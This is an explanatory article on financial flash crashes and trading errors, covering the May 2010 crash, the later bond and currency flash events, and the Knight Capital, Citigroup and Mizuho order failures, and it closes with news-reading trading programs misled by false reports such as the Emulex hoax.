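CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the official report's emphasis on the seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale, and that Waddell & Reed had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed defended itself similarly when regulators first began examining the futures market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that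 the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the gap between bids and offers had widened for less than a second during its sale.

The volume figures are correct but not very reassuring, because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. It is better to compare the program's sales with how many contracts investors wanted to keep. In the minutes before the low, investors taking lasting positions sold, as a group, about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap, so by this measure the seller was very large. This doesn't prove that the market would have held steady without the program, since some of the buyers came only because prices had fallen.

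A better objection is that prices rose during the second half of the sale. If the program alone had been enough to push prices down, they should have kept falling when it more than doubled its pace. The official account can explain the rise by a change in liquidity, since sales that overwhelmed a nearly empty order book did little harm once buyers had returned. But that would mean the state of the order book explains at least as much of the crash as the seller does.

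In Kyle and Obizhaeva's price-impact model, portfolio insurance accounts for about half of the 1987 fall, but a sale of the size made in 2010 should have lowered prices by only about 0.6%. Prices fell 5.1%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the sale had a larger effect because it was unusually fast. That may be right, but the sale's size alone can't explain most of the fall in their model.

Sources also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade at once against existing bids. If it only posted offers and waited for buyers, it didn't directly push the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who studied the seller's own trades, reported that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders. If so, much of the sale did trade at once against existing bids.

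### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders had caused the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this with a record of every E-mini trade over four days, including which account was on each side. *The Flash Crash*, the later journal version of their paper, describes the method most fully. The researchers first identified accounts that traded often in the three days before 6 May but held little at any one time. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Because they used only earlier trading to sort the accounts, unusual behaviour during the crash couldn't affect which group an account belonged to.

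The amounts that each group could absorb were small next to the sale.

| Quantity on 6 May 2010 | E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| The full selling program | 75,000 |
| Largest combined position of high-frequency traders | about 4,000 |
| Largest combined position of market makers | about 1,500 |

In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a presentation of the results, Kyle concluded that high-frequency traders held positions too small to cause or prevent the crash. Other traders bought most of the contracts that long-term investors couldn't absorb. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time, which spread the shortage of buyers from Chicago to New York.

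High-frequency traders could still make the crash worse. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped again as they did so. The 2014 revision of the study describes a subtler effect. When only a few contracts remain at the best bid, fast traders tend to sell to those last buyers and then post new orders at the next price down. On a calm day this speeds up each small price change by a few milliseconds, and the changes cancel out. When there are many more sellers than buyers, nearly all the changes are downward, so each one brings the next a little sooner. Slower market makers keep buying just before the price drops, which gives them less reason to go on bidding.

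Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in that version that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. They are more careful in the journal version, which compares changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. They found that high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, and that this pattern was the same during the crash as in the days before it, while the market makers' pattern changed. They draw no conclusion about cause from these statistics, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

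These results contradict the popular story that the fast traders in Chicago panicked and left. Their share of E-mini volume did fall, from 34% over the previous three days to 29% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded many more contracts than usual. The danger was closer to the opposite. They carried on with a strategy that was fairly harmless in a normal market after the market had stopped being normal. (Some fast firms did withdraw from individual shares, which this study doesn't cover.)

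The study is also less independent of the official report than it looks. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, and the regulators' staff based part of their account on an early version of the paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Outside researchers can't easily check the study, because the CFTC later closed academic access to the data. The closure also stopped the team from estimating how much fast traders had cost the market makers.

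### When the link between markets fails

Menkveld and Yueshen explain the depth of the fall differently. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise it, the arbitrage that normally keeps the prices of the E-mini and SPY in line may have broken down during the crash and the recovery.

Arbitrage spreads a fall from futures to shares, but it also lets sellers of futures reach buyers in the share market. If the E-mini is 1% cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells SPY, so buyers in both markets absorb the selling. If arbitrageurs stop, perhaps because they no longer trust the prices or fear that exchanges will cancel half of a trade, the other buyers of futures have to absorb all the selling, and the futures price can fall much further.

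In the official account, arbitrage spread the crash from futures to shares, while in Menkveld and Yueshen's, the loss of arbitrage made the crash deeper. Both could be true at different moments, since arbitrageurs may have spread the early fall and then pulled back when prices moved too fast. That would also help explain why a large but not unprecedented sale had such an extreme effect for a few seconds. The seller would still be part of the explanation, because something had to put the futures market under pressure.

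### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had adapted commercial software to place large sell orders a little above the best offer and to move them whenever the market came near. These orders almost never traded, but other traders could see them and might conclude that heavy selling was coming.

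On 6 May these orders came to about $200 million, and Sarao's software replaced or modified them about 19,000 times before he cancelled them. The authorities estimated that they made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini book at the time. The CFTC claimed that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers that preceded the crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted using false orders to manipulate the market. This was not an admission that he caused the crash, and neither offence required prosecutors to show that he had. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement.

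Sarao's orders could have affected the market without being filled. Market makers look at the order book to judge which way the price is likely to move, and if they see many more offers than bids, they may lower or withdraw their own bids. So his orders may partly explain why the E-mini had so few bids by early afternoon. But the bad news from Europe could have had the same effect, and it is hard to tell how many of the missing bids were due to each.

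It is much harder to argue that he was the main cause. He had been spoofing since 2009, and the market had not crashed on the other days he did it. According to the authorities' own timeline, he switched off his program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He never intended to sell the $200 million of contracts he offered, while the fund company's program did sell about $1.9 billion of contracts before the pause.

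The comparison with other days has to cover the other traders as well as Sarao, though. The fund company had also sold 75,000 contracts before without a crash, and high-frequency traders were active every day. But on 6 May the company sold in a new way, in minutes instead of hours, while Sarao and the high-frequency traders used their old methods. This makes the company's choice of program a better candidate for the trigger than Sarao or the high-frequency traders, although it could do so much damage only because the market had very few bids.

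### What people agree on and what they don't

Hardly anyone now disputes that bids in the E-mini were scarce before 2:32, that a large automatic sale ran while prices fell, that fast traders held only small positions, and that the worst prices in individual shares came after many firms had stopped trading. Most people who have studied the crash also accept that it took several of these things happening together to cause it.

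The accounts disagree about what would have happened if one factor had been missing. If the sale had taken five hours, the market might well have ended the day with an ordinary loss, as the official account implies. If CME Group is right, another seller could have set off a similar fall in such a thin market. Trading data show who bought and sold, but not which bids people would have posted if the program had sold more slowly or Sarao had placed no orders.

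## Later sudden price moves and the part played by high-frequency traders

Since the crash of 2010, prices have also jumped or plunged and then largely reversed in the markets for government bonds and currencies, which are among the largest in the world. Official investigators examined three of these events closely.

| | US Treasury securities, 15 October 2014 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Yen, 3 January 2019 |
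|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest move | ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points | about 9% down against the dollar | 3% up against the dollar |
| Time taken | about 6 minutes | about 40 seconds | about 30 seconds |
| Recovery | most of it in 5 minutes | about three-quarters in 12 minutes | about half in a few minutes |
| Usual trading at that hour | very busy | very quiet | very quiet |
| Trigger | none found | no single trigger found | none found for the sharpest move |

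### US government bonds in 2014

The US government borrows by selling Treasury securities. The yield on one of these bonds is the return to someone who buys it and holds it, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The sudden drop in yields in October 2014 was therefore a jump in prices.

At 8:30 that morning in New York, the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), a surprise of that size would normally lower the ten-year yield by 0.02 percentage points. The yield fell 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Many investors had used borrowed money to bet on rising interest rates, and some were closing those bets, which probably added to the fall. The order books thinned over the next hour. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the book for the ten-year bond held about a fifth of the usual amount of orders for that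 time of day.

At 9:33, with no further news, the yield started to drop from 2.02% and reached 1.86% just over six minutes later. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. The staff looked for a mistyped order, a chain of stop orders or an exceptionally large trade, and found nothing that explained the move.

They did find out a lot about who was trading. The report calls firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by computer program, "principal trading firms". Many of them are high-frequency traders, though some of the smaller ones are not especially fast. As the price rose, these firms accounted for 73.5% of trading in the ten-year bond, compared with a little over half on a normal day. They kept the gap between their bids and offers narrow but offered to trade much smaller amounts. The banks instead widened the gap between theirs, and for short periods they offered almost no bonds for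 sale.

These facts could support either blaming the fast firms or defending them. The firms accounted for most of the fall in the size of the order book, because they normally supply most of its orders. But as prices rose, they also supplied about 80% of the orders that remained at the three best prices, because the banks had pulled back further.

Some of their programs were also pushing the price up. One group sold to buyers, as a market maker does, while another bought aggressively. The staff found that most of the aggressive purchases increased a firm's existing position. Purchases that reduced a position could have been harmless, since a market maker who has sold a lot of bonds may need to buy some back. The fast firms' combined position barely changed, because their programs' purchases and sales largely offset each other.

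Sometimes two programs at the same firm traded with each other. These self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year bond while prices rose, compared with 4.2% over the whole day. They also accounted for almost a fifth of the apparent excess of buying over selling. As in 2010, the trading figures exaggerated how much anyone wanted to buy and keep. The staff couldn't tell whether self-trading had affected the price.

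Traders in the futures market can see only the ten best prices on each side. At about 9:39, the rise brought some large sell orders into view, and prices began to fall around the same time. Most of these orders never traded. Seeing them may have persuaded other traders that the rise was over, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

### The pound in 2016

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, carried out the official inquiry into the fall in sterling. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), divides the event into stages. Just after midnight in London, heavy selling pushed the pound from $1.26 to below $1.25 in eight seconds. The market still worked fairly well at this stage, and the spread hardly changed.

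At seven minutes and 15 seconds past midnight, with the pound at $1.24, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling for ten seconds. The main currency platforms had no such safeguard and carried on trading. Within another 19 seconds the pound had dropped to $1.20, and at moments several platforms had no bids at all. The pound traded as low as $1.149 on one major platform.

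The fall began ten seconds before the Financial Times published the article that some early reports blamed for it. The article was about the French president's demands over Brexit, which he had made in public hours earlier. Investigators had almost no evidence of a mistyped order or deliberate manipulation, but they couldn't rule out either.

The evidence of automatic selling was better. To protect itself, a bank that has sold put options on the pound must sell more pounds the further the pound falls, much as portfolio insurers had to sell shares in 1987. Some options also take effect or end at a set exchange rate, which can force a bank to make a large sale all at once.

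Using records from 12 banks, the investigators estimated that this hedging and customers' orders, including stop orders, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales as the pound fell from its highest price to its lowest. Trading on the two platforms they studied totalled only about £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. Comparing these figures exaggerates the automatic selling, because the platforms normally handle only a small part of sterling trading and the banks didn't have to make every sale at once. The required sales levelled off near the pound's lowest price, so the fall may have ended because the programs and their owners had little left to sell.

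The pause in Chicago may have made matters worse. Some market makers check their prices against the futures market and use it to offset their risk, so they stopped quoting when it paused. A five-second pause had seemed to help in 2010, when it gave buyers time to return to the market where the selling was. In 2016 sellers could continue in other markets during the pause. The BIS investigators couldn't separate the effect of the pause from that of the steep price fall just before it.

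During the 2016 sterling flash crash, large banks, principal trading firms and firms serving small investors all stopped quoting at some point, for between two and 30 minutes. Many needed a manager's approval to restart. Because it was night in London, the people in charge at some firms were less used to trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reports that a Bank of England staff paper found the later price drops were abnormal, although individual trades were mostly small.

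### The yen in 2019

Before the yen jumped, Apple cut its revenue forecast, citing weakness in China and some other countries, and investors moved money into the yen in an orderly way. Then, with no important new information, the yen rose 3% in about 30 seconds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) records that the spread against the dollar widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. The Australian dollar started to fall about half a minute after the yen's jump and briefly lost about 7% against the yen.

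Many small investors in Japan had borrowed yen at low interest rates to hold currencies that paid more, a strategy known as the carry trade. They lose money when the yen rises. If they lose too much, their brokers forcibly liquidate their positions by buying yen, which pushes it up further.

The yen jumped at an especially bad time, 7:36 a.m. in Tokyo on a public holiday, when New York had finished trading and the Japanese banks that normally make markets were closed. Japanese brokers usually check customers' losses at around 7 a.m. and make these forced sales even on public holidays, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

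The Reserve Bank of Australia thought automated traders had probably contributed in two ways. Some market-making programs switch off when prices behave strangely, and some other programs bet that a rising price will keep rising. Traders told the Reserve Bank that people at banks and investment institutions had stopped the Australian dollar's fall by choosing to buy it, and that market-making programs may then have come back once the price settled. But currency trading is spread across so many separate platforms that the Reserve Bank couldn't be sure about the causes or the recovery.

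### Why quiet hours are only part of the explanation

Two of the three events happened when few people were trading. Bank of England staff tried to measure how much the time of day mattered by comparing sterling's spread with its price swings over the four days before the crash. For the same swing in price, the spread widened almost seven times as much at night as during the day. Their estimates were very uncertain, and even the night-time estimates didn't predict how wide the spread became after the first minute of the crash.

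The Treasury event shows that a market can be busy and still have a thin order book. Trading volume during those 12 minutes was six to ten times its average. In all three events, market makers offered to trade less, or at worse prices, just as other traders wanted to trade more.

These price moves also had no trigger large enough to explain them. By contrast, the Swiss franc's rise of about 41% in 20 minutes in January 2015 had a well-known trigger. The Swiss central bank had just stopped holding the currency down against the euro. Automated market makers withdrew then too, so their withdrawal doesn't show that a price move was baseless, though it can make a justified move excessive.

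Market makers also disappear for reasons other than automation. The BIS investigators noted that prices had also skipped over large ranges in markets where people traded by voice. BloombergQuint's *Danger Lurks for Currency Market If Volatility Recurs, BIS Says* reported a 2019 warning from two BIS economists that currency dealers under stress might save their limited capacity for favoured customers. A customer who spreads orders over many platforms could then find few dealers willing to trade.

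### How common are very small crashes?

If fast trading makes markets fragile, we might expect many small crashes as well as a few famous ones. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for such crashes, and for similar upward spikes, in US share prices. They counted one whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo, they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011.

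That is about 14 per trading day across all the shares they studied. (*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) gives the rate as almost one per day, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

Johnson and his colleagues argued that people no longer take part at these speeds and machines alone set the price. They gave their evidence in an earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made events rarer by the same factor. As they included shorter and shorter events, the pattern broke down at around the limit of human reaction times.

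This is good evidence that very short events differ from longer ones, but not that groups of competing programs cause them. A single large order can cause one. The sale of 1,200 shares in the example order book went through four prices by itself, and a larger order in a thinner book could easily produce ten downward steps in a few milliseconds. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined the role of single large market orders in these events, comparing 2007–08 with 2014 and 2021, and described the mechanisms as still controversial.

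The 0.8% threshold is also a problem, because a move that size is much less unusual in a volatile share than in a calm one. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and Johnson and his colleagues thought this might link the tiny crashes to the financial crisis. But bank shares were extremely volatile in those years and would have crossed a fixed threshold more often anyway. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* goes further and suggests that the small events might build up into a large meltdown. Upward spikes were about as common as crashes, though, so the events don't simply add up to a fall.

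The count also starts in 2006, so it can't show whether such events were rarer before fast trading became common. Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach looked further back, at breakdowns in which a share's order book becomes so thin that its price moves to an extreme, and found some in every year from 1993 to 2011. Apart from during the financial crisis, breakdowns became less frequent after new US market rules took effect in 2007, even though high-frequency trading was growing. This is evidence against the idea that fast trading has simply made share prices more fragile. But most of their period came before the bond and currency events, and a fall in single-share breakdowns doesn't rule out a greater risk of many shares failing together.

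### Steady in one share, unsteady in many

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues tested that difference in 2018 using Nasdaq data for 2008 and 2009, which identify trades by high-frequency firms. For each share, they took the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these moves, buying as prices fell and selling as they rose. The researchers found little evidence that these traders had caused the moves.

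But the result reversed when several shares made extreme moves at the same time. High-frequency traders then took more liquidity than they supplied.

A firm that spreads its risk over many shares can lose far more when they all move together. Suppose it makes markets in the shares of 100 companies and typically gains or loses $10,000 on each in a bad hour. If the shares move independently, many gains and losses cancel, and the firm typically gains or loses about $100,000 overall (10,000 × √100). If they all move together, it gains or loses $1 million. A firm that stops trading after losing $300,000 can usually absorb a bad hour when shares move independently, but not when they all move together. Its programs may then sell what they hold while other firms are doing the same.

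The study covers many more events than the official inquiries do, but most were small. A typical share has about two of these "extreme" moves in a trading day of 2,340 ten-second periods. High-frequency traders' behaviour in such moves is only a rough guide to what they would do in a crash like that of 2010. Even in a crash like that, they may not all act alike, since in the Treasury event some of their programs supplied liquidity while others took it.

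The evidence suggests that high-frequency traders who make markets usually lower other people's trading costs, and that they are least dependable when many prices move together. But in 2014, banks withdrew further than high-frequency traders did.

A good average can also hide which sellers lose money. In a made-up example, suppose fast market makers save each seller 1 cent a share on 999 days out of 1,000 and cost each seller $1 a share on the remaining day. Someone who sells the same amount every day gains about 0.9 cents a share on average. But someone whose broker sells automatically after a large fall may sell only on the bad day and lose $1 a share.

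## Faulty software and mistaken orders

Nobody found a trigger large enough to explain the bond and currency moves of 2014, 2016 and 2019. When a firm sends orders by mistake, investigators can usually tell what went wrong from the firm's own records. The two best-documented cases are Knight Capital in 2012, where faulty software mishandled correct orders, and Citigroup in 2022, where software that mostly worked carried out a mistaken order.

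### Knight Capital's retired code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router SMARS took customers' orders from other parts of the firm, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other venues. On 1 August 2012 the router sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault back nine years.

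In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent small orders to fill a customer's order, and it used a counter of the shares traded to stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could still send orders but would not stop when the customer's order was complete.

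In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. Knight meant the code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" ran the new function on servers with the new code, but it ran Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

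On 27 July, Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

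When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff saw large positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response when trouble starts on the day of a software change. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

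Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

### A loop without a working stop condition

A router like this runs a loop. It works out

shares still to trade = shares ordered − shares already filled

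and sends another small order if the answer is above zero. Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router sends orders for 100 at a time. After three trades the answer is zero and the loop ends.

In Knight's case, one part of the firm's systems registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the count of filled shares never reached the part of the router that sent the orders. In the example, the answer would still be 300 after the third trade and after the three-thousandth. On average, each of the 212 customer orders produced about 19,000 trades.

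A working stop condition limits the harm to the size of the order. Without one, the harm is the rate of trading multiplied by the time it takes somebody to intervene. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so even a quick human response would have been expensive. The same is true of any program that repeats an action, such as sending payments or official letters: the harm grows with the rate and the time it runs.

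The automatic selling of 1987 depended on falling prices, but Knight's router would have kept sending orders even in a calm market. It also had no working stop condition, whereas the selling program of May 2010 ended after 75,000 contracts.

One protection against a broken loop is a second limit that doesn't depend on the same count. Knight had a $2 million limit on the holding account for trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order, but going over the limit didn't block new orders. The unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit. The screen that staff used to watch positions didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check should have exposed the fault almost at once.

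Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes. The firm changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks before orders reach the market. Knight's investors lost far more, because its shares fell by 75%. A group of Wall Street firms rescued the company to keep it out of bankruptcy, according to *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013), which also gives the figure for the fall in shares.

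Before the SEC published its findings, they favoured a theory from the market-data company Nanex that Knight had released its test software by accident. Nanex had noticed that somebody kept buying at the best offer and immediately selling at the best bid, which loses the spread every time. In one company's shares, the trader lost about 15 cents on every pair of trades, about 40 times a second. The trading data revealed this pattern, but finding its cause required Knight's internal records.

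### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how this became an order for $444 billion. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth over $7,600.

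One field on the screen should have revealed the error, because it multiplied the number of units by the price of the index to give the basket's value. But the price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

The system then opened a warning box with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss all at once without reading them, and this trader did. One soft block concerned the basket's total value, which Citigroup called the "wave notional". Because the price feed was down, it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The Prudential Regulation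 Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message.

The trader clicked OK on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount, so a clearer warning might not have prevented the sale.

The hard blocks were the only controls between the trader and the trading algorithm that didn't depend on the trader's attention. They limited the order for each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares, but no hard block limited the basket's total value. The basket contained 349 stocks, so the average order was about $1.3 billion, and most of the orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole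 basket.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which prevented a far larger disaster. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell.

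A tighter price check would have reduced the sales. The trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved by 15% after the order arrived, and on 2 May this check suspended only eight orders. The threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when Citigroup raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

The staff who monitored orders didn't stop the sale either. The team responsible for the trader's desk was on leave and had handed over to a stand-in desk eight minutes before the order. The stand-in desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. While Citigroup's own algorithm was selling, the stand-in desk was calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about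 the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

The trader found the mistake while checking whether a colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected the risk display to show a bet of over $1 billion on shares rising, but it showed an $800 million bet on shares falling, which was growing quickly.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders, though they name no other cause. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million.

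The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time and had never tested an order's path through all of them. Such a test could have shown how the price feed's failure affected the later checks.

### An order that nobody could cancel

Citigroup's trader managed to cancel the sale after a few attempts, but Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, could not cancel a mistaken order it placed on 8 December 2005. One of its employees meant to sell a single share in J-Com, a recruitment company making its stock-market debut, for 610,000 yen, but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. The employee pressed Enter twice to get past a warning about the price. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares.

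Sumida gives the timings from a Tokyo court judgment in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*. A colleague at Mizuho entered a cancellation 85 seconds after the order, when 1,822 shares had been sold. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's system reported that the order was already complete. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it, without success. About four minutes after the first attempt, it had sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed.

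The fault was in the exchange's software. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors and Concerned Parties* explains that the exchange didn't allow J-Com's shares to trade more than 100,000 yen away from their first price that day, so it treated the order at 1 yen as an order at 572,000 yen, the lowest permitted price. The software couldn't cancel a repriced order while buyers were still trading against it, so the cancel command failed when a seller would need it most. The exchange had at first wrongly blamed Mizuho for filling in the cancellation incorrectly.

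Staff at the exchange spotted the order at about 9:28, moments after it arrived. They could have halted trading, but they expected Mizuho to cancel the order, and some worried that a halt would deny other investors the chance to trade. Mizuho ended the sale by buying against its own order. Eight seconds after Mizuho finished buying, the exchange called to say it had decided to halt trading.

Mizuho lost almost 40 billion yen, which the Los Angeles Times (2005) put at $331 million. In 2013 the Tokyo High Court ordered the exchange to pay 10.7 billion yen plus interest for failing to halt trading. The court didn't award damages for the software error, because the system had run for more than five years without trouble and the judges weren't persuaded that the error had been easy to find. The court held Mizuho 30% responsible. Japan's Supreme Court refused to hear the appeals, so the judgment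 became final in 2015, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Conclusion Of Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

### Losing money and moving the market

Knight lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup, but Citigroup's mistake seems to have done more to move a whole market, probably mainly because its orders were all to sell. Knight bought some stocks and sold others, so its net purchases came to only about $350 million, while Citigroup sold hundreds of stocks at once in 13 countries. The earlier study of Nasdaq trading found that high-frequency traders tend to take liquidity when many shares make extreme moves together. A public holiday in Britain may also have left fewer buyers in the market.

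In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, it made up more than half of trading, and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

These price moves also help explain Knight's losses, since its own orders often pushed prices against it. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it built up. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, roughly what one would expect if it sold during a brief 4% fall and bought the shares back after prices recovered.

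Mizuho's loss was more than four times the value of J-Com, which was worth less than 9 billion yen at its issue price. *Wrong order slams Mizuho's finances* (2005) reports that the error also triggered some of the year's biggest losses on the Tokyo exchange. News of the mistake probably worried investors and led them to sell other shares, since J-Com was too small for sales of its shares to have caused those losses directly.

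The fall in May 2022 lasted only a few minutes, so the feedback gain was probably well below 1 that morning. The same $1.4 billion of sales could have done more harm in a market where many borrowers were already close to forced liquidation.

Better monitoring would have helped Citigroup most, because its trader took about ten minutes to notice anything wrong. It would have helped the other two firms less. Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing from the start of trading, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Mizuho found its mistake in under a minute and a half, but then needed almost eight more minutes to stop the sale.

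## False news read by machines

At Citigroup, the firm's own trader entered the wrong number. A program that trades on news reads text written by strangers, so an error can come from outside the firm.

### From a sentence to an order

A program that trades on news needs the news in a form a computer can use. According to *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters both sold a service that tagged individual words in their articles and scored each for how good or bad it sounded. Trading programs added up the scores to judge whether the news was good or bad for a company or the whole market.

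Suppose a program adds up the scores of the words in each headline and sells 1,200 shares whenever the total is −4 or less. "Explosions" scores −3, "injured" scores −2 and every other word scores 0. The headline "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" scores −5, so the program sells. Its sale lowers the price, which triggers stop orders and sales by trend-following programs that never received the headline.

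Nothing in this chain checks whether the report is true. The score measures only how bad the news sounds. "No explosions in the White House and nobody is injured" also scores −5, so a program this simple would sell on the denial. A language model can interpret the word "no" correctly, but it can't determine from the wording alone whether there was an explosion. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gave three language models a fake press release from 2000, and all three sold their whole position.

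To catch a false report, a firm has to check who sent it, whether it is new and whether an independent source confirms it. The firm can do this before its program trades on the report, but programs that respond only to price have no report to check.

### Emulex and United Airlines

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, was losing money on a bet that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. According to the SEC (2000), he sent a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distributor where he had recently worked. In it he claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts and that the company would restate a reported profit as a loss.

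Internet Wire issued the false press release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August. A news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13, and over the next 16 minutes the shares fell by almost $61, about half the previous day's price. Nasdaq then halted trading after Emulex told it the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75. Jakob made more than $241,000 and later received a 44-month prison sentence (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

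People probably did most of the selling. Rogow (2013) wrote in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that programs that trade on keywords had probably existed for almost a decade, so they would have appeared a few years after the hoax. But the SEC's account doesn't separate sales by people from sales by programs.

Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Investors lost far less, because only 2.3 million shares changed hands in those 16 minutes. Even if all of those shares had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have received only about $140 million less than they would have before the fall. The same caution applies to the much larger sums that news reports gave for later cases.

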